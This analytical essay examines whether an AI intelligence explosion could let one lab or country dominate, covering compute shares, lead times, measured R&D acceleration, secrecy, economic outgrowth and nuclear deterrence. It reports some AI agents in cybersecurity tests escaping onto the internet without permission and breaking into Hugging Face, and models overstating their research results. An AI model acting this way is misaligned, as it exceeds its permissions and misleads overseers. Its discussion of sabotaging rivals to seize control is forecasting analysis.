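Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10% to 15%, and the five laboratories' combined share at probably less than half. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. In the scenario *AI 2027*, the leading company has 20%. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. It could move that half to research during an intelligence explosion, but only once, and it would lose the revenue.

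OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some laboratories rent from their competitors. Anthropic rents chips from Google, and in 2026 it agreed to pay Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, up to $15 billion a year to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100 equivalents and part of another. The laboratory with the best AI in the world could therefore depend on a rival for the computers that run it, and the rival could switch them off.

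Google comes closest to having everything the process needs. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, much of it in chips that Google designs itself. But about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, and it relies on other companies to manufacture its chips.

Compute may become more concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If these two laboratories had 20% of the world's compute between them and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as the chip industry, which would need enormous investment to keep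 up.

### Data

Until AI can do all the research itself, laboratories need data from people. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Laboratories already pay experts to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models. Data on AI research is easier to collect, because a laboratory can record its own employees. Even so, Forethought thinks a lack of data could considerably delay the automation of AI research.

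Forethought expects two further problems once AI does the research. First, an AI that is already better than human experts can no longer learn the best methods from them. It would have to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each problem for much longer. Second, there would be no existing writing about the AI's own inventions. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs as well as the original paper. An AI that invented a replacement would have to write much of that material itself.

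Forethought argues that these problems would slow every step by about the same proportion, so each step could still be shorter than the one before. If every step took 50% longer, the 17 months calculated by Chan and colleagues would become about 26. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. But this assumes the problems won't get worse as AI moves further from anything people have written about. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quotes Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who expects the need for data to slow an explosion because AI first needs data to master research on new models.

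A laboratory can check many research results without outside help, for example by measuring whether a new algorithm trains a model faster, but it cannot learn to run a hospital that way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broad abilities that the economy needs. Progress in narrow abilities could accelerate inside a laboratory while broad abilities improved much more slowly.

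After the explosion, the laboratory would need data from outsiders. Forethought expects its AI to learn new jobs from about as many examples as a person needs, or fewer. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, the AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Many companies might refuse to help, because what they know about their work is their main advantage over competitors. The laboratory could offer them shares, or a version of the AI that no other company may use. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. An explosion could start and finish inside one laboratory, but thousands of other companies would have to cooperate for its effects to spread to the rest of the economy.

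### Tasks that people still have to do

If AI cannot do some part of the research, people become the bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows how much research a laboratory could then do with unlimited compute:

maximum research = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the amount of research the human researchers could do by themselves, α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. The formula applies when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5 and AI can do half the tasks, the laboratory can do at most four times as much research as its people could do alone. The maximum rises to 100 times as much if AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to 10,000 times at 99%. If σ is 0.2, automating 90% of the tasks allows at most about 18 times as much.

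So a few tasks that are hard to automate would limit the explosion, but it could still be large. Nobody has good data on which tasks these will be or how well other work can make up for them. The laboratory already employs people who do these tasks, so it would not need outside help, but it would have to stop its competitors from hiring them.

AI may also improve only some parts of the software. Suppose a laboratory splits its compute equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any compute, the total needed would fall only by half. Other parts may already be close to their limits. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

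### Waiting for training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the third doubling of software quality takes 2.6 months, and every later one takes less. From then on, software would have to double in quality faster than the laboratory could train a new frontier model.

The laboratory could avoid part of this delay by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, which can take days or weeks. More efficient algorithms would also shorten training. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that such gains could keep speeding up both training runs and experiments. But if training becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.

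These waits do not make a laboratory depend on anyone else, but they give its competitors more time to copy what it already has.

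## How far ahead the leading laboratories are and how fast others catch up

In the historical technology races that Bostrom examined, the runner-up was between one month and five years behind the leader. The leading AI laboratories of late 2026 seem to be closer together than most of those rivals were. Anthropic and OpenAI have public models of about equal ability, Google is not far behind, and models that anyone can download trail by several months. The laboratories' unreleased models are harder to compare.

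### The best public models

Differences in scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Cunningham and colleagues used to measure AI's abilities, can also be roughly converted into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little under four weeks of progress.

In October 2026, the top five scores belonged to three companies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give 169 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and 166 for both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. At the usual pace, a five-point lead equals about four months of progress.

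Fable 5.2's lead lasted about a week. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with it, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the index. OpenAI could not have built a new model in eight days, so it must have been working on this one before Fable 5.2 came out. A gap in points therefore shows how much progress separates two models, but not how long the trailing company will take to close it.

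Google also caught up quickly. Its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September, and Gemini 4 Argon scored nine points more in the middle of October. (Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones, so the company's real progress in those weeks was probably less dramatic.)

A lead of even a few points is evidence of greater capability. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*, GPT-6 Astra is 99% likely to be more capable than Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower, but only 72% likely to be more capable than Opus 5.5, which has the same rounded score.

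Which laboratory leads also depends on the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. A laboratory could match its rivals on the general index and still lead in the skills that speed up AI research, which are the ones that matter for an intelligence explosion.

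### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can run and modify them. These open-weight models show what people outside the leading laboratories can use.

Researchers measure how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding the first date on which a closed model scored at least as high and counting the time between the two scores. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, matching a GPT-5.4 score from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model had reached 60 by June.

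This method can make the lag look too short, because closed models improve in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 in January and its successor scores 160 in July. An open-weight model that scores 151 in August has passed the January model, so the method compares it with the July model and finds a lag of one month, even though the open model scores nine points lower.

Something like this may explain a discrepancy in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had been, on average, four months and 8 points behind since January, but at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

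Most other measurements of the lag fall between three and seven months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it for two recent models, and Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, averaged it over 18 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test in which models reason about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

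| Models | Lag behind the best closed or American models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average over 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Dborin |
| Best open-weight model, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |
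| Open-weight models, furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models, general ability, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |

The lag does not seem to be shrinking. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months and about 7 points, and the June 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Dborin fitted a line to the main Artificial Analysis index that projected open-weight models would catch up completely on 3 December 2026, but he doubted the projection because the average over all 18 benchmarks had stayed flat. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind.

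A laboratory several months behind could still do serious damage, even if the leader is well ahead on every benchmark. Bogaart and her colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received, worked out which flaws the fixes repaired, and built web pages that could steal files from a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human help, but the model failed against Chrome.

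### What the laboratories have not released

All these lags are gaps between release dates. If the leader waits three months to release a finished model and the follower releases its own immediately, the real lag is three months longer than the public one. If both wait equally long, the public lag is about right.

Laboratories delay releasing their models, but outsiders rarely learn for how long. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public two weeks later, and must have had it internally before that. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The company sells Fable to everyone, with strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos only to organisations it has approved. Rivals can therefore get a fair idea of the model's general ability by using Fable, but the safeguards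 hide some of what Anthropic can do in those two fields.

Counting unreleased models can also change how fast progress appears to be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump in the spring of 2026, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. He thinks this explanation no longer works once the company's internal models are included.

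### Whether progress has already accelerated

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with much better access than outsiders usually get. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on unreleased models, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

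The estimate is uncertain. The public evidence for it is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and different ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The estimate also applies best to tasks with clear answers. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Doubling overall progress would mean speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why in three steps. (She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

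1. A model's capability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If algorithms normally account for 60% of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve about 2.7 times as fast for the total to double.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments. If both matter equally and the compute for experiments does not grow any faster, the speedup of the researchers has to be the square of 2.7, or about 7.
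3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10.

Anthropic's employees informally report a speedup of about 12 from the company's internal models, which fits the estimate. The fit is less impressive given METR's uncertainty, because the first two steps of the calculation turn an overall speedup of 1.3 into about 2 for researchers, and an overall speedup of 3 into about 19.

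Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that AI coding agents alone at least doubled what a researcher gets done, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Chan and colleagues report that the share of approved code written by AI at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but AI may write longer code than people do.

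The AI Futures Project takes METR's findings to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which surprised most outsiders. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier forum post, put the speedup at 1.15 to 1.2 for AI progress as a whole. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the project's fastest forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. They place Anthropic about five months ahead of the acceleration in *AI 2027*, and now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

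Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, the company said in an amended securities filing that it had crossed it. The company based this more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed.

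Other tests found that AI still does poorly at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method.

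Epoch AI also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work. The models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at designing experiments and interpreting results, and none could reliably replace an employee. Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met that standard.

AI can fail in these ways and still speed up research a lot. A researcher who has a good idea can now ask AI to write the code, run the experiment and collect the results, and may finish in a day what used to take two weeks. But people still have to supply the best ideas, and rivals can hire those people.

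### Whether it has happened in more than one laboratory

Nobody has published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google, which have said only that their staff use AI in nearly all technical work. Stewart (2026), in an October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions sharply rising spending on AI coding inside OpenAI, which suggests heavy use but is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

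When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic may have accelerated more than the others, but METR offers two other explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

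Judging by public scores, OpenAI seems to have kept up. If Anthropic and OpenAI had been level in October 2025, and only Anthropic had then doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year, Anthropic would now be 14 points ahead. Instead, their best public models are roughly tied. OpenAI may have accelerated too, Anthropic may have started from behind, or Anthropic may have much better models that it has not released. The first explanation seems the most natural, since both companies use similar tools for similar work, but only internal data from OpenAI could confirm it.

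Selling a model may spread the acceleration even when the seller keeps its methods secret. *My picture of the present in AI* speculates that most people at Google DeepMind might be using Anthropic's models as part of a deal for compute. If so, every improvement Anthropic sells could speed up one of its main rivals. Anthropic would still have its newest models first and decide how many of them to run on its own research.

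### How improvements reach other laboratories

**Publication.** OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its weights and training method. Within days, a team at Berkeley reproduced the central effect for about $30 in a small model that solved number puzzles. That model was far from a frontier model, but it shows how quickly others can reproduce a published idea. R1 also shows that a secret idea may not stay exclusive for long.

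**Staff moves.** Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and its models now match OpenAI's. A few departures can therefore eventually create an equal competitor, though Anthropic needed years and billions of dollars. In mid-2025, Meta hired more than ten researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, some with enormous pay packages. Meta also had a large supply of compute, but none of the five best scores in October 2026 was Meta's. New employees bring what they know about a method, but their new employer still has to rebuild the data, software and teams that made it work.

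A laboratory can **train its model on a rival's outputs**, which developers call distillation. In 2025, DeepSeek found that a mid-sized model did better after imitating a larger one than after the kind of practice that had produced DeepSeek's reasoning models. The model solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems after the practice, and 73% when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers from its much larger R1 model.

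A laboratory can catch up partly by training its model on the outputs of a rival's model. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic's figures do not measure how much the companies' own models improved as a result. The method also requires access to the rival's model, so it cannot be used on systems that a laboratory keeps internal.

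Theft and leaks can help others catch up. In February 2023, Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA models with approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Many people already had those weights, and a frontier laboratory's best model would be harder to get. Thieves can also take the knowledge needed to build such a model. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China.

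Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the weights, if a laboratory soon trains an AI that can replace its researchers. A shortage of compute would limit what China could do with them, as it does in *AI 2027*. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

AI could make such thefts more common. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately coordinated instead. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, although nobody had told them to. A government that wanted a rival's weights could use similar agents to steal them, although the rival could use its own agents for defence.

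### Signs of growing secrecy

Anthropic allowed METR to study its research but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If this is true, Anthropic has methods or results that its rivals lack and could use. But Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might also have had other reasons for discretion. Outsiders cannot judge how valuable the missing evidence is.

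The public also learns about internal progress late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. That delay of almost four months is about as long as the lag of open-weight models. A fast intelligence explosion could be mostly over before anyone outside the laboratory read that it had begun.

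Companies are also making their products harder to copy. *Anthropic's replication tests signal a security threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic now seals Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation. The reasoning is usually more valuable to train on than the final answer because another model can learn from it how to reach the conclusion.

Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 with researchers from frontier laboratories, universities and elsewhere. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected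 companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Limited compute came up in ten, since chips that serve customers cannot run research at the same time. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a laboratory would lose money by renting out those chips at close to the normal price. Another participant expected laboratories to train a large model, never release it, and use it to teach the cheaper models they sell. Customers would then get a useful product, and rivals could copy only the cheaper models.

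Money was also the main reason for expecting release. Interviewees mentioned pressure from investors and the need for revenue in ten interviews, and a startup founder pointed out that a laboratory may have to raise another $20 billion every year. Anthropic's behaviour in November 2026 fits both predictions. It sold its new model to the general public for less than the previous one, four days after METR published an assessment that lacked most of the key evidence.

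The interviews are only a rough guide to what researchers believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured. The researchers' reasons may be more useful than the count, because they indicate when secrecy would grow. A laboratory that needs revenue to buy chips has to keep selling good models. It can stop selling them if it has enough money to wait and its AI becomes so productive that another month of research is worth more than a month of sales.

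## Whether the leader could take control of the rest of the world

A laboratory with far better AI than anyone else's would still have to use it to gain power over other people's land, factories and armies. The laboratory, or the country that controls it, could try to do this with weapons. It could also grow its own economy until every other economy was too small to matter, or claim resources that nobody owns yet, most of which are in space.

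### Outgrowing everyone else

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Forethought's Tom Davidson argues that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. If AI and robots could do all the work that people do, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce still more output. Growth would keep getting faster, and the largest economy would grow fastest.

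Suppose the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's and both grow by 3% a year. The leader is then 14 years ahead. If both economies later come to double every two years, that 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's.

Davidson considers four objections. The first is that countries trade, and countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it, since they produce the other 75%. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

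Davidson thinks the United States could come to produce most of the world's output by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. The United States now produces one dollar for every three produced elsewhere. If its output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, it would produce eight dollars for every three, or about 73% of the total. By the same calculation, China would go from about 20% to two-thirds.

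This comparison is generous, because much of Britain's rise came before it had factories. The economic historian Angus Maddison put Britain's share of world output at about 3% in 1700 and 9% in 1870. A threefold rise would bring the United States to only about half. Britain also never came close to half, so its history doesn't show how hard the last part of the rise would be.

A bloc would have an easier start. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, by Davidson's rounded figures. That is just over the half they would need, and they would fall short without Australia.

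The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to build the most advanced chipmaking machines. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and could soon make up the loss if its economy was doubling every year or faster. It could also cut trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. But the losses might not be equal, since a leader without ASML could easily lose more than the countries that still had it.

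Another objection is that people may refuse to join a group that tries to outgrow the rest, because the same could later happen to them. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks this would not stop a single country, whose government can prevent a region from breaking away, or a bloc held together by a shared ideology.

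Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to invent each technology, while followers can copy it by buying a robot and taking it apart. AI is also worth most when it works with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. He imagines American AI telling German workers how to make advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots would then build the next generation of robots, also in Germany.

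Such a sale makes both companies richer, but it reduces America's share of future output because other German firms learn from the product. For America to outgrow the world, its government would have to forbid sales that American companies badly wanted to make. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow everyone else, but only through a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the United States and its allies would most likely do this by extending their present limits on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized control of a state might also attempt it.

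### Whether copying would be fast enough

Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that people copy at human speed. If China were making progress at 100 times the normal pace, American engineers would still need months to take apart a new Chinese product and make their own version, and by then it would be obsolete. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he uses a similar argument to explain why nobody took over the world during the Industrial Revolution. Spies had decades to work and an entire economy to steal from, whereas a company in an AI takeoff might have to protect its ideas for only a few years or months.

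Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with extra clues. Davidson had assumed that other countries would also have powerful AI, whereas Kokotajlo had assumed that one country would have superintelligence for months while the others had nothing close to it.

Under Kokotajlo's assumption, Davidson partly conceded the point. He estimated that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times as many researchers, who would also think four times as fast and be much smarter. If Germany were using Chinese AI that was six months behind, it might then be unable to copy American technology quickly enough.

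Like Bostrom, Kokotajlo expects fewer leaks once AIs have replaced a laboratory's staff, because rivals could no longer hire away or bribe its employees, or plant a spy among them. Davidson agrees that spying would decline but thinks most ideas spread through products and publications. The leader's companies would still want to sell their products abroad.

Kokotajlo argued that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month lead, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. It would sell software, drugs and films, spend the money on minerals, and convert its factories to make robots. If progress were 100 times as fast as normal, six months would bring 50 years' worth of ordinary military progress. But he added that if Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, the Americans would probably catch up quickly.

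Davidson asked why Israel would win, when an Israeli AI company would have far more customers and suppliers abroad than at home. Kokotajlo had assumed the company and the government would work closely together, although he thought the company might be able to outgrow the world by itself.

Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how long the physical part would take. Davidson expects the software explosion to slow down, which would let others build AI that is about equally good. If robots and factories then need many more years to multiply, the followers would still have time. Kokotajlo expects the leader to control more than half of the useful economy by that point. He gives a 5% to 50% chance that superintelligent AIs could design and build microscopic self-copying machines within three months. No country has anything like a factory that can fully copy itself, so neither man has much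 evidence about how fast one would multiply.

### One company against the world

In an appendix, Forethought considers whether a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's compute, lobbying for favourable rules, or sabotaging its rivals. It would then control nearly all the world's mental work.

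The company would still lack machines. Davidson values the world's factories, equipment and other productive capital at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy, so it would have to build machines that build more machines. He supposes it starts with $1 trillion of machines and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the machines double every month, it ends with $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined. If they double once a year, which was his estimate for the period just after AI matches people at all work, it ends with only about $1.7 trillion.

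After his discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson thought he should have started his calculation later, when the software explosion was ending and the AI could design much better robots. He now thinks the most plausible version is a company with a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital, which doubles in one month at first and then faster. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would reach $16 trillion, or 4% of the world's capital. To pass the world's $400 trillion within six months, it would have to double its capital every 17 days on average, and Davidson would still bet against that.

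A company can prevent copying more easily than a country can, because it decides what to sell. But it would need help from other companies, which might demand a large share of the profits. For example, ASML could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo thinks a superintelligent AI would get around this by hacking ASML, buying it, or paying its suppliers to switch sides. Davidson replied that such companies keep their secrets on offline computers and in their employees' heads, and that starting again with the suppliers would take months. He was more persuaded by sabotage, because ASML would have no other partner to wait for if the leader could stop everyone else from building equally good AI for years.

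### Resources that nobody owns

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined, and Davidson thinks a temporary lead might be enough to capture it.

Expansion into space could make a country's lead permanent. Technology on Earth will presumably reach its limits, and slower countries will then catch up. But if a country produces 90% of world output when expansion into space begins, and takes 90% of the solar system, it can keep that share after the others have the same technology.

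It is less clear whether a country could *increase* its share this way. A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if the others realised what they would lose by waiting. The advantage of going first depends on how fast the machines in space multiply. Suppose two countries send out identical self-copying machines six months apart, and neither interferes with the other. The first country ends up with about 59% of whatever the machines reach if they double once a year, and over 98% if they double every month.

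The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming territory in space, but a country with the only working space fleet could ignore it. Its rivals would have a better chance of stopping it by attacking the launch sites and factories on Earth that it would need until its industry in space could support itself. Kokotajlo accepts that the leader would eventually have to conquer territory or expand into space to keep the rest of the world from catching up.

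### Military superiority and nuclear weapons

Supporters of the dominance doctrine, as described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, also expect advanced AI to produce swarms of autonomous drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and defences that stop nuclear missiles. The leader could then disarm everyone else with little loss to itself and shut down their AI programmes.

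Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle, and they also limit what a country could gain from economic growth. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea. The United States still cannot force either Russia or North Korea to give up anything it considers vital, because both can threaten nuclear war. When Winter-Levy put this argument to Davidson, Davidson replied that a country so far ahead economically would eventually have the technology to remove the threat.

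To do that, it would have to eliminate its rival's second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to try:

- **Destroying every weapon at once.** One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single one could be disastrous. Radar hardly works through seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which they can hide under nets or surround with decoys.
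- **Stopping the order to fire.** Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed.
- **Shooting down the missiles.** They fly at about 20 times the speed of sound and arrive within half an hour. The United States is considering a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

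AI could help with all of these, and it is well suited to searching satellite images for missile trucks. But the leader could never rehearse the whole attack, and its president would have to trust an untested system with the survival of the country's cities. Some strategists would accept less than complete success, because losing two cities is much less bad than losing twenty. Most academic experts on deterrence think an attack would not be worthwhile even if it destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's weapons.

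Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a disarming first strike has been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defender gains the advantage. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar and laser satellites to find submarines, and underwater drones to follow them. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would make political leaders less reluctant to order one.

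Pimpale's figures don't quite support this. He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example assumes the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold cut would only make it cost as much as the missile. Even the tenfold cut looks hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. He gives the example of a satellite sensor that sells for over $100,000 but contains a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

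A country that could disarm its rivals might also choose not to. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the United States still had only about 50 bombs in 1948 and could not have been sure of winning quickly. His other examples, Vietnam and Afghanistan, concern what happens after an attack. The United States had far better technology than its enemies in both wars, but lost them after years of trying to impose its will.

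LawAI argues that if nuclear deterrence survives advanced AI, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If deterrence does not survive, LawAI argues, countries that expect to lose their deterrent will take great risks to keep it.

### Theft and sabotage

Rivals could also try to stop the leader from getting far enough ahead to take control. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that the leader may need to be many levels of AI ahead, for instance at level 30 while its rivals are at level 15. According to the paper, people who favour a race seem to imagine that, at some level of AI, a lead of one level would give the leader power over everyone behind it.

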